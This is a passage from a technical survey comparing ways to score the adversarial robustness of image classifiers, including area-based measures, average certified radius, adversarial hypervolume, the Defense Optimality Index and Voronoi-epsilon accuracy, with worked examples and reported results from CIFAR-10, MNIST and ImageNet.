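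| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Size S where accuracy falls to 10% | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, from Madry's group | 90.9% | about 0.03 | 0.0124 |
| ResNet-44 by Woods and colleagues | 68.4% | about 0.07 | 0.0197 |

If a curve falls in a straight line, the area is that of a triangle, ½ × S × (clean accuracy − N). This formula gives 0.0121 and 0.0204, close to the measured values.

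The ResNet-44 has the larger area, although its clean accuracy is 22.5 points lower. The curves cross at an RMSE of about 0.013, which for a CIFAR-10 image is an ℓ2 norm of 0.72. The adversarially trained network is therefore still more accurate at RobustBench's ℓ2 size of 0.5. Woods and colleagues reasonably argue for counting sizes beyond the crossing, because a change of 0.013 would generally be invisible. But someone who mostly expects unaltered images would choose the adversarially trained network.

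On ImageNet, Woods and colleagues reported an ARA of 0.0053, 2.4 times the previous best, which was their figure of 0.0022 for the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues. The 0.0022 almost certainly comes from certificates. A later paper measured a mean certified ℓ2 radius of 0.863 for Cohen and colleagues' noisiest ImageNet classifier, and dividing that by the square root of the 150,528 values in an image gives 0.0022. Because the 0.0053 comes from an attack, the comparison is between an upper estimate for one network and a lower bound for the other, and the true ratio could be much smaller than 2.4.

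### Three classifiers with an area of 1.5

The plain area can be the same for classifiers of quite different quality. Kim and Malde (2020), in *Proper Measure for Adversarial Robustness*, gave an example with a single input number x. The negative class is spread evenly between −2 and −1, and the positive class between 1 and 2. The classes are equally common, and three classifiers label all of the data correctly:

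- f₁ has its boundary at 1, right at the edge of the positive class;
- f₂ has one boundary at 0 and another at −4, below which it answers "positive" again;
- f₃ has its only boundary at 0, halfway between the classes.

Kim and Malde regard f₃ as the ideal classifier. Its minimum distances are spread evenly from 1 to 2 in both classes, so their mean is 1.5. For f₁, the distances run from 0 to 1 for positive inputs, with a mean of 0.5, and from 2 to 3 for negative inputs, with a mean of 2.5, so the overall mean is also 1.5. The extra boundary of f₂ is at least 2 away from every data point, and the boundary at 0 is at most 2 away, so f₂ has the same minimum distances as f₃.

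| Size | f₁ | f₂ and f₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

An upper limit below 3 breaks the tie between f₁ and f₃ in favour of f₃. With a limit of 1, for example, f₃ has an area of 1 and f₁ has 0.75. A baseline of 50% also puts f₃ ahead, with a score of 0.625 against 0.25 for f₁. Kim and Malde use no baseline, and they call the tied figure of 1.5 the accuracy-robustness area.

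Neither change separates f₂ from f₃, because their robustness curves are identical and so is every number computed from them. Kim and Malde object to f₂ because it labels inputs below −4 as positive although the nearest data are negative, but a robustness curve does not show this.

### Average certified radius

Researchers who work on randomized smoothing usually summarise a certified curve by its average certified radius. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, used it because two models are hard to compare unless one is better at every radius. The average certified radius is

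ACR = (1/n) × the sum of the certified radii of the n test images,

where a misclassified image has a radius of zero. It equals the area under the certified curve, by the same identity as before. Because each certified radius is a lower bound on the minimum distance, the ACR is a lower bound on the mean minimum distance.

Zhai and colleagues compared their training method, MACER, with an earlier method by Salman and colleagues that uses adversarial training. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a noise level σ of 0.5:

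| Method | Size 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | 50% | 44% | 38% | 29% | 23% | 0.709 |
| MACER | 66% | 53% | 38% | 19% | 12% | 0.726 |

MACER is 16 points ahead of the other classifier on clean images but 11 points behind at size 1.75. These differences could matter a great deal to someone choosing between the two, but they nearly cancel in the averages, which differ by only about 2%.

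The average also favours noisier classifiers. MACER's ACR rises from 0.556 at σ = 0.25 to 0.792 at σ = 1.0, while its clean accuracy drops from 81% to 45%. The same increase in σ also raises the upper limit of the area from 0.95 to 3.81, with the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image.

### Why easy inputs dominate the average radius

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using the ACR to evaluate smoothing. It reviews 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on the ACR alone, although their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

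They begin with a classifier that always outputs the same label, on a problem with two equally common classes. It is right about half the images, and every noisy copy of those images gets the correct label. The only limit on their certified radius is the number of copies used to estimate the probability p_A of the most common label. With enough copies, the ACR of this useless classifier can exceed any number. The other classifier in their example labels every image correctly on 90% of noisy copies. With σ = 1, the scores are:

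| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although the two classifiers stay the same. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead because the other classifier's true certified radius is only 1.28. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores 1.9. Subtracting the baseline that Woods and colleagues use would fix this particular problem, since it gives the constant classifier a score of zero.

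A baseline wouldn't remove the broader bias towards easy images. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gets very steep as p_A approaches 1. Its slope is about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5 but more than 1,000σ near the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image therefore adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one, and improvements that leave p_A below 0.5 add nothing.

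Sun and colleagues tested whether this bias could account for published progress by designing a training recipe to favour easy images. After a warm-up period, the recipe discards training images with a low p_A. It then shows the network the remaining images with larger certified radii more often, and searches for noise that fools the network on images it usually classifies correctly. The table compares this recipe with plain training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the best earlier method by ACR, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

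| Training | ACR | Size 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Easy-image recipe | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

The easy-image recipe has the highest ACR and the lowest clean accuracy of the three. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best published method's ACR gain over plain noise, depending on σ. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly easy and hard images influenced training. On average, the gradients from easy images were 0.45 times as large as those from hard images under plain noise, and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS.

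This is strong evidence that a rising ACR can hide losses on hard images. The gains are still real, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress at large radii. At radius 1.75, CAT-RS certifies over four times as many images as plain noise, so someone who cares about perturbations of that size has good reason to prefer it.

Their own experiments also show that concentrating on easy images need not hurt clean accuracy. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard training images without the other two changes left clean accuracy almost unchanged (81.2% against 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy at every larger size they measured below the limit. Using only the search for adversarial noise lowered clean accuracy to 76.7%. So the loss at small sizes seems to come more from that search than from ignoring hard images, at least at this noise level.

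Instead of the ACR, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p_A across test images, measured with many noisy copies. One model is better than another if, for every p between 0.5 and 1, it has a larger share of images with p_A of at least p. At a fixed σ, each p corresponds to one radius, so this criterion is equivalent to dominance. The ranking holds for any number of noisy copies, but it leaves models with crossing curves unranked, which is the problem the average was meant to solve. Sun and colleagues also suggest reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius.

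Average radii and areas are still used. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats the ACR as an important quantity, alongside certified accuracy. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses the area under the certified curve to choose one noise level for each method, then compares the methods at individual radii. This is a more modest use of the area, but the choice of noise level still favours the sizes that contribute most to it.

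### Adversarial hypervolume

The measures so far treat a correct label as correct, whether the network assigns it a probability of 51% or 99%. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed the adversarial hypervolume, which takes this confidence into account. For each image and size ε, let m(ε) be the correct label's probability minus the highest other probability, under the perturbation of size ε that makes this difference smallest. Negative values count as zero. The hypervolume is the average over images of

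(1/ε_max) ∫ m(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max.

They approximate the integral by running an attack at ten equally spaced perturbation sizes. For CIFAR-10, they set ε_max to the sizes RobustBench uses, 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Replacing m(ε) with 1 whenever it is positive would give the average robust accuracy over the same range.

Guo and colleagues wanted to separate models that have nearly the same robust accuracy. Under ℓ2, for example, their own small network and one by Rade and colleagues have robust accuracies of 76.28% and 76.34%, but hypervolumes of 0.725 and 0.589. Guo and colleagues' network is about three percentage points more accurate on clean images, so the two curves differ, but by much less than the gap in hypervolume would imply.

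Confidence is a poor guide to robustness, because it can change while the network's labels stay the same. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct label one unit higher than the other. The usual conversion into probabilities gives 73% and 27%, a margin of 0.46. Multiplying both scores by five raises the margin to 0.99. Like the rescaling that can make PGD fail, this leaves the robustness curve unchanged, but it increases the hypervolume.

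Guo and colleagues' own results show how far the two measures can diverge. These are three of their CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 92.44% | 72.35% | 0.429 |
| Guo and colleagues | 90.15% | 54.70% | 0.462 |
| The same, trained without synthetic images | 86.60% | 40.84% | 0.563 |

Hypervolume ranks these networks in the opposite order to both clean and robust accuracy. The last network has a higher hypervolume than every network in Guo and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison under ℓ∞, although it resists perturbations of 8/255 on only two images in five. They attribute its score to overconfidence and conclude that an evaluation needs both hypervolume and robust accuracy. A more cautious conclusion is that hypervolume shouldn't be used to rank classifiers unless their confidence is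 first put on a common scale.

### The defense frontier and the Defense Optimality Index

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed scoring each classifier against the best result that any classifier in a pool achieves. For each test image x, they take the largest minimum distance found for any model f in the pool:

d*(x) = max over f of d(x; f).

The curve built from these distances is the defense frontier. It usually doesn't match any single model's curve, because different models are the most robust on different images. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier. Both areas run from a perturbation size of zero to the size at which the frontier reaches zero.

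No model's distance on any image can exceed the frontier's, so every model's curve has already reached zero by that upper limit, and the limit cuts nothing off. By the area–mean identity, the index is simply

DOI(f) = mean of d(x; f) / mean of d*(x).

The denominator is the same for every model, so the DOI ranks models by their mean minimum distance. Scionis and colleagues call the ranking independent of ε, and it doesn't require choosing a single reference size. But it weights all sizes equally, including sizes far larger than any the models' designers had in mind.

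These are the five highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, measured with the 12,000-query attack ensemble, beside their AutoAttack results at the customary size:

| Model | DOI | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 87.7% | 66.5% |
| Cui and colleagues | 83.8% | 67.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 83.7% | 67.8% |
| Pang and colleagues | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 79.5% | 64.8% |

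The model by Gowal and colleagues leads the index by almost four points but is 1.3 points behind the next two models at 8/255, so it must do better at other perturbation sizes. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is first at 4/255 but only fourth on the index, with 75.0%. The three models above it, all by Singh and colleagues, score from 79.5% to 83.9%.

The index also depends on the norm. The top ℓ∞ model on CIFAR-10 is thirteenth under ℓ0, fourteenth under ℓ1 and sixteenth under ℓ2.

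### Whether a new model can reorder the others

Since the frontier depends on the pool, adding a model can change every score. It can't change the order of two models already there, as long as their measured distances stay the same. The ratio of their two scores is the ratio of their mean distances, and the frontier cancels out. Suppose the pool contains models A and B, tested on two images, and someone adds C:

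| Model | Distance on image 1 | Distance on image 2 | Mean | DOI before C | DOI after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 80% | 52% |
| B | 2 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 73% | 48% |
| C | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | – | 78% |

C raises the frontier on image 1 from 4 to 8, so the frontier's mean goes from 3.75 to 5.75. Both older scores fall sharply, but A stays ahead of B.

The index would lose this property if the score were the average, over images, of a model's distance divided by the frontier's distance on the same image. Adding C would then lower A's score from 79% to 54% and B's from 75% to 63%, reversing their order, because C raises the frontier on image 1, where A did well. Scionis and colleagues prevent such reversals by averaging over images before dividing the areas.

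The ranking of models can still change if the attacks change. Under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, a model by Zhong and colleagues was third with the 4,000-query ensemble and fourth with the 12,000-query one, because the extra queries reduced its measured distances more than those of a model by Jiang and colleagues. If researchers redesigned the ensemble each time they added a model, the new model could indirectly change the order of the others. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, though, the order was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

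A classifier that always outputs the same label would make the area under the frontier infinite, because no perturbation makes it wrong on images that have that label, and the frontier would never reach zero. Anyone who opened the pool to all submissions would have to exclude such classifiers or set an upper limit by hand. Scionis and colleagues have fixed and released their pool so that researchers can compare new models against the same frontier.

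### Fixed limits, normalisation and the curve itself

Measuring every model up to the same upper limit keeps the area finite for a constant classifier, stops a few very robust images from supplying most of the score, and gives every model the same range. The choice of limit can still affect the ranking. For example, the averaging and single-feature classifiers swap ranks at a limit of 0.27. Researchers should therefore choose the limit before they see the results and explain their choice.

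Dividing the area under the curve by the width of the range gives an average robust accuracy, which is easier to read than an area. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), a study of a classifier that learns from examples as they arrive, does this for ℓ∞ sizes from 0.05 to 0.35. The division can't affect the ranking if every classifier has the same range, but the choice of range can. This range leaves out clean accuracy and the size 8/255 (about 0.03).

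Dividing the area by clean accuracy is riskier, because it gives the mean distance among correctly labelled inputs, which a classifier can raise by getting fragile inputs wrong. For the five inputs with distances of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.30, this score is 0.12. If the classifier also mislabelled the second input, its clean accuracy would drop from 80% to 60%, but the score would rise to 0.153. Cinà and colleagues warn that the undivided area depends on clean accuracy, and so doesn't allow a fair comparison between models that start from different levels. That concern is sensible when comparing attacks, but a ranking of classifiers should take clean accuracy into account.

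Publishing the curve beside the number lets readers compare models under other weights and limits. Scionis and colleagues plot the curves of all 30 models for this purpose. They concede that the area doesn't show whether a model is stronger at small or at large perturbations, and advise users to consider which sizes matter most for their application. When the average comes from a minimum-norm attack or from certificates, plotting the curve takes no extra computation of distances, because the average already uses them.

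## Which perturbed inputs should count at large sizes

Areas and dominance tests often include perturbations much larger than the usual ones. Robust accuracy relies on the correct label staying the same throughout the allowed region. Once ε is large enough to turn one class into another, a classifier has to mislabel the inputs whose class has changed to get a high score.

### When the allowed regions overlap

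Suppose a dataset contains only two points, A at (1, 1) and B at (2, 1), with different labels. Their ℓ2 distance is 1, and the adversary can move each point anywhere within a disc of radius ε around it.

- If ε is below 0.5, the discs don't touch, and a classifier with its boundary halfway between the points has 100% robust accuracy.
- If ε is at least 0.5 but below 1, the input (1.5, 1) is in both discs. Any label for it is wrong for either A or B, so robust accuracy can't exceed 50%.
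- If ε is 1 or more, each disc contains the other data point. A classifier that labels A and B correctly has a robust accuracy of 0%, but one that gives every input A's label has 50%.

At an ε of 1, robust accuracy therefore ranks a constant classifier above one that makes no mistakes on the data. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2023), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, argue that this trade-off comes from the usual definition of robust accuracy, which lets the adversary use real examples of other classes as attacks. More data or better training can't remove the trade-off.

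In an earlier preprint, Kim and Malde gave an example where this happens at every ε above zero. One class is a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 1), and the other is the horizontal axis, which touches the circle at the origin. An adversary can move the point (0.5, 0) from the axis onto the circle by shifting it up only 0.134. Kim and Malde take the ideal boundary to be the parabola y = x²/4, because every point on it is equally far from the two classes. But choosing a classifier by its robust accuracy at any fixed ε above zero would favour one that mislabels some of the data near the origin.

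### How far apart real classes are

Whether real datasets have this problem depends on the distance between their classes. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in four standard datasets are well separated, based on the ℓ∞ distances in the table. Each is the smallest distance between two training images with different labels, excluding the few duplicated or noisy images. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

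| Dataset | Usual ε, according to Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The allowed regions around two differently labelled training images can't overlap until ε reaches the value in the last column. For CIFAR-10, this value is about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. For MNIST, the usual sizes of 0.1 and 0.3 are both below the value, but 0.4, which some papers use, is above it.

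These measurements cover only the images in each dataset. MNIST contains only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures of a handwritten 5, and some of the others could be much closer than 0.737 to a 3 in the dataset.

### Perturbed images that change class

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for perturbed pictures whose true class has changed but whose label from the classifier has not. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples. Robust accuracy counts them as successes because the classifier still outputs the original label. A constant classifier is the extreme case, since it never changes its label.

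A less extreme case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This makes it highly robust under ℓ∞, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and stay on the same side of 0.5 when perturbed. But Jacobsen and colleagues show that a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can become identical after this step.

They also built an example in which one flaw causes both kinds of error. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier tells the spheres apart by computing an input's length from all but ten of its coordinates. An adversary can move a point around the outer sphere, shifting its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere. The adversary can also use the ignored coordinates to move a point from the inner sphere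 to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. Ordinary robust accuracy detects only the first error.

In a follow-up paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how often small perturbations change the class of an MNIST digit. For each digit, their algorithm found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and then moved the digit towards it within the size limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

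| Perturbation | Class changed, algorithm | Class changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 of 784 pixels on average | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, size 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, size 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These figures limit the robust accuracy that a good classifier should have. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would fail at size 0.4 on at least the 88% of digits that a person could turn into another digit, so its robust accuracy would be at most about 12%. At the usual size of 0.3, the limit would be about 74%. The samples are small, but they show that higher robust accuracy on MNIST isn't always better, even at a size where the training images of different classes are still well separated.

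Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at size 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm altered at that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even for images that people read as another digit.

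Robust networks made this kind of mistake more often than an ordinary one. Of the 21 digits that changed class at size 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people on seven (33%), and a network adversarially trained at that size agreed on none. The sample is small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks at a range of sizes. The larger the training size, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits.

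Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test set contains few such digits. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a network can rely on regularities that wouldn't hold for handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues give as an example the number of pixels brighter than one half. In MNIST this number helps identify 8s, even under perturbations of size 0.4, although it presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

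### Human labels for attacked photographs

MNIST is unusual because researchers have trained networks to resist very large perturbations of its images. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images lose their original class even at 8/255.

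Their best network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the attack succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and many of those images clearly showed an object of the wrong class.

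| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimates for people assume that they would correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. The attacks also targeted the network, so perturbations designed to confuse people could lower their score further. On the other hand, the three labellers misread about one in ten of the same images before the attack, so some of the 727 may already have been unclear. Three labellers from the research team are too few to settle the exact figure, but the study is good evidence that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255.

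Invalid images explain only part of the network's failures. It also failed on 1,902 valid images, or 19% of the test set. Dropping the invalid images doesn't fix the opposite error, which is counting the original label as correct on a perturbed image that belongs to another class. Some of the 7,371 images that the network got right may have such perturbed versions within 8/255.

People can notice perturbations that are much too small to make them misread the image. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that human subjects could usually tell that an image was perturbed at 4/255 and above, and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. The paper suggests that 8/255 may be too large for a truly successful attack. Visibility matters if a person will inspect the images, but a horse can still be easy to recognize under visible noise, and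 a classifier should still label it correctly.

### Genuine adversarial accuracy

The most direct solution is to check the true class of every perturbed input. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) does this for synthetic data, where a formula determines the class. It recomputes the true class after each attack and counts the attack only if that class is unchanged. Photographs have no such formula, and asking people to label every attacked image would be slow and expensive.

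Kim and Malde instead use the nearest data point as a substitute for the true class. Their measure, genuine adversarial accuracy, works as follows for a finite dataset and an ε above zero:

1. For each data point x, take the inputs x′ whose distance from x is exactly ε and that are closer to x than to any other data point.
2. Leave out any data point that has no such inputs.
3. Compute the share of the remaining data points for which the classifier gives the correct label of x to all of these inputs.

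At ε = 0, the measure is clean accuracy. An input with a single nearest data point counts only for that point, and only at the size equal to its distance from that point. In the example with A at (1, 1) and B at (2, 1), inputs with a first coordinate below 1.5 count only for A, and those above 1.5 count only for B. The classifier with its boundary at 1.5 now scores 100% at every size, and the constant classifier scores 50%.

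This also separates f₂ from f₃ in Kim and Malde's example of three classifiers with an area of 1.5, because f₂ drops to 50% at sizes above 2 and f₃ never drops. But the example shows two awkward features of the measure. The score of f₁ is 75% at sizes between 0 and 1 and then rises to 100%, so a higher score at a larger size doesn't mean a classifier withstands all smaller perturbations. And although the data fill two intervals, only the four endpoints count at sizes between 0 and 1, because every input near an interior point is closer to some other data point.

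### Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy

The inputs at exactly distance ε can also form several disconnected pieces, which makes them hard for PGD to search. Kim and Malde therefore proposed a second version that includes all smaller perturbations too. It uses the Voronoi cell of x, which is the region of inputs at least as close to x as to any other data point. Kim and colleagues later named this version Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy. It is the share of data points x for which the classifier gives the correct label to every x′ that satisfies both conditions:

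- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε;
- x′ is inside the Voronoi cell of x and not on its edge.

Under ℓ2, the inputs in both the ball and the cell form a convex region, so PGD can search it by moving the point back into the ball and then into the cell after each step. The score can't rise as ε increases, because the region only grows. If ε is less than half the distance from x to its nearest neighbour, the cell contains the whole ball, so the result for x is the same as under ordinary robust accuracy.

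Neighbours of the same class also limit the adversary, so the score depends on how densely the data are sampled. Suppose two points of one class lie at 0 and 0.2 on a line, and the classifier wrongly switches to another label at 0.5. The points are 0.5 and 0.3 away from the switch, so ordinary robust accuracy on them is 0% at ε = 0.6. Under the Voronoi-epsilon measure, the adversary can't move the first point to the right beyond 0.1, where the second point's cell begins. Only the second point fails, and the score is 50%. Without the second point, the score would be 0%. Comparisons between classifiers therefore need the same set of data points as well as the same ε.

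### Why the 1-NN classifier comes out best

A 1-NN classifier gives each input the label of its nearest data point. Kim and Malde proved that this classifier has the highest possible genuine adversarial accuracy at every perturbation size on the data it was built from. They say the same holds for the Voronoi-epsilon version.

At size zero, each data point is its own nearest neighbour, so the 1-NN classifier labels it correctly. At any larger size, the measure includes only those perturbed versions of a data point x that are closer to x than to any other data point. The 1-NN classifier gives these inputs the label of x, which is the correct label under this measure. The classifier therefore scores 100% at every size.

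Any other classifier that scores 100% at every size must be almost identical to 1-NN. Each input inside the cell of x counts as a perturbed version of x at some size, so the classifier has to give it the label of x. The cells cover the whole space, so the classifier can differ from 1-NN only on their edges.

The proof depends on these assumptions:

- **Each data point has one correct label.** If two identical images had different labels, no classifier could score 100% even at size zero.
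- **Inputs on the edges of cells don't count.** Otherwise an input halfway between two classes would need two labels at once, as in the case of overlapping discs.
- **The distance used to draw the cells is also the one that determines the nearest neighbour.** The proof works for any distance, but a 1-NN classifier based on ℓ2 might not be optimal if the measure uses ℓ∞.
- **The classifier uses the same data points as the test.** Without this, the nearest data point in the test could have a different label from the nearest one in the classifier's own data.

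The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, under which the label of the nearest data point is correct for every input. The theorem shows that clean and robust accuracy no longer conflict once the regions stop overlapping. The 1-NN classifier is robust in a useful sense only if the nearest data point usually has the right label.

### Noisy labels, poor distances and new images

Real data often violate the assumption that each input has a single correct label. Kim and Malde show three pairs of MNIST training images that have different labels but look confusingly alike and are only 2.4 to 3.1 apart in ℓ2 distance. Yang and colleagues found an SVHN image that appears twice with different labels.

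If labels are partly random, collecting more data makes the 1-NN classifier less robust. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, independently of the image. As the dataset grows, every image gets closer to some example with a wrong label, and a tiny perturbation is enough to reach it. A vote among the k nearest examples solves this if k is large enough. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proved that such a vote approaches the robustness of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always outputs the most probable label. But the theorem requires k to grow at least as fast as √(dn log n), where n is the number of examples and d the number of features. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this expression is about 41,000 before multiplying by the theorem's constants, so the theorem offers no practical choice of k for a dataset of that size.

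The choice of distance is a deeper problem. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch altered in two ways, each change having an ℓ2 norm of 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds noise that is hard to see. No ℓ2 limit can allow the noise and exclude the pineapple. A suitable distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would make no mistakes. Kim (2023), in *On the Significance of Distance in Machine Learning*, also acknowledges that an appropriate distance is often hard to find. So although Voronoi cells prevent real examples from counting as attacks on each other, an image inside a cell may no longer show the same object.

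The theorem also doesn't cover new images. Kim and Malde point out that a 1-NN classifier built from the test data is optimal on the test data, but one built from the training data may not be optimal there. A new image can be closer to a training image from another class than to any from its own class, even if the classes never overlap. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this "misalignment".

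Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, proved a guarantee that applies to new images. Suppose the nearest training image of the correct class is 10 away and the nearest one of any other class is 12 away. A perturbation of length 1 can increase the first distance to at most 11 and reduce the second to no less than 11, so no shorter perturbation can change the label. In general, the guaranteed size is half the difference between the two distances. If the classes are separated by a distance d₀, the guaranteed size approaches d₀/2 as the training set grows, because the nearest image of the correct class gets arbitrarily close. For complex images, getting near d₀/2 could take far more data than anyone has.

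*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) defines the ideal classifier from the whole distribution rather than from particular data points. It takes the Bayes-optimal classifier and extends each region's label to the surrounding inputs. The resulting classifier withstands larger perturbations where other classes are farther away. Its robust accuracy, measured at these varying perturbation sizes, equals the ordinary accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier, so it gains robustness without losing accuracy. This definition allows for noisy labels, but it still depends on the chosen distance.

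### 1-NN against adversarially trained networks

Hagai and Weiss tested whether 1-NN is also robust in practice. They made 45 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, such as dogs against frogs, and another 45 each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On every problem, they compared an ℓ2 1-NN classifier with networks trained by TRADES. For CIFAR-10, one version of TRADES used the recommended settings and another used the best of 600 settings for each problem. A third version trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations.

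They measured ordinary robust accuracy, without Voronoi cells. For CIFAR-10 they used an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74, which is the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. These are the average results on test images:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.74 | Average of the two robust accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
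| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 58.5% | 14.1% | 36.3% |
| TRADES, best settings | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% | 50.6% |
| TRADES, both norms | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% | 50.7% |

The 1-NN classifier has the highest average robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 18 to 20 points below that of the TRADES networks. It also trails the better TRADES networks by about 14 points under the ℓ∞ perturbations used to train them. Its lead in the average comes entirely from the ℓ2 test.

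That lead mainly reflects how badly the TRADES networks do at that perturbation size. Each problem has two balanced classes, so a constant classifier would score 50% in every column. This would nearly match the best TRADES networks on the average, and the 1-NN classifier beats the constant classifier by only three points under ℓ2.

The ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.74 is about 3.5 times RobustBench's and is enough to turn a black pixel white, although Hagai and Weiss describe the perturbations as only slightly different from those used in training. Every ℓ∞ perturbation of size 8/255 is also within this ℓ2 limit, so the ℓ2 test is strictly harder than the ℓ∞ test. The comparison favours the networks in one respect, because Hagai and Weiss calculated the 1-NN results exactly but estimated the networks' results mainly with one of AutoAttack's four attacks. The networks' true robust accuracy could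 therefore be lower.

On MNIST, the best TRADES networks scored 97.1% at the ℓ∞ size they trained on, 0.3, while 1-NN scored 79.4%. Hagai and Weiss report that 1-NN did better at an ℓ2 size of 8.4, but that size is several times the distance between some real digits of different classes. A classifier robust at that size would have to mislabel some of those digits, so the ℓ2 comparison is a poor basis for ranking.

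In a second experiment, Hagai and Weiss compared 1-NN with all 69 ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10 then available on RobustBench. The 1-NN classifier had higher ℓ2 robust accuracy than almost all of them. This supports the narrower point that adversarial training protects networks mostly against the perturbations they trained on. Hagai and Weiss don't recommend classifying images with 1-NN on raw pixels, because its accuracy is far too low. They suggest applying it to features that represent images better.

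### Training with Voronoi cells

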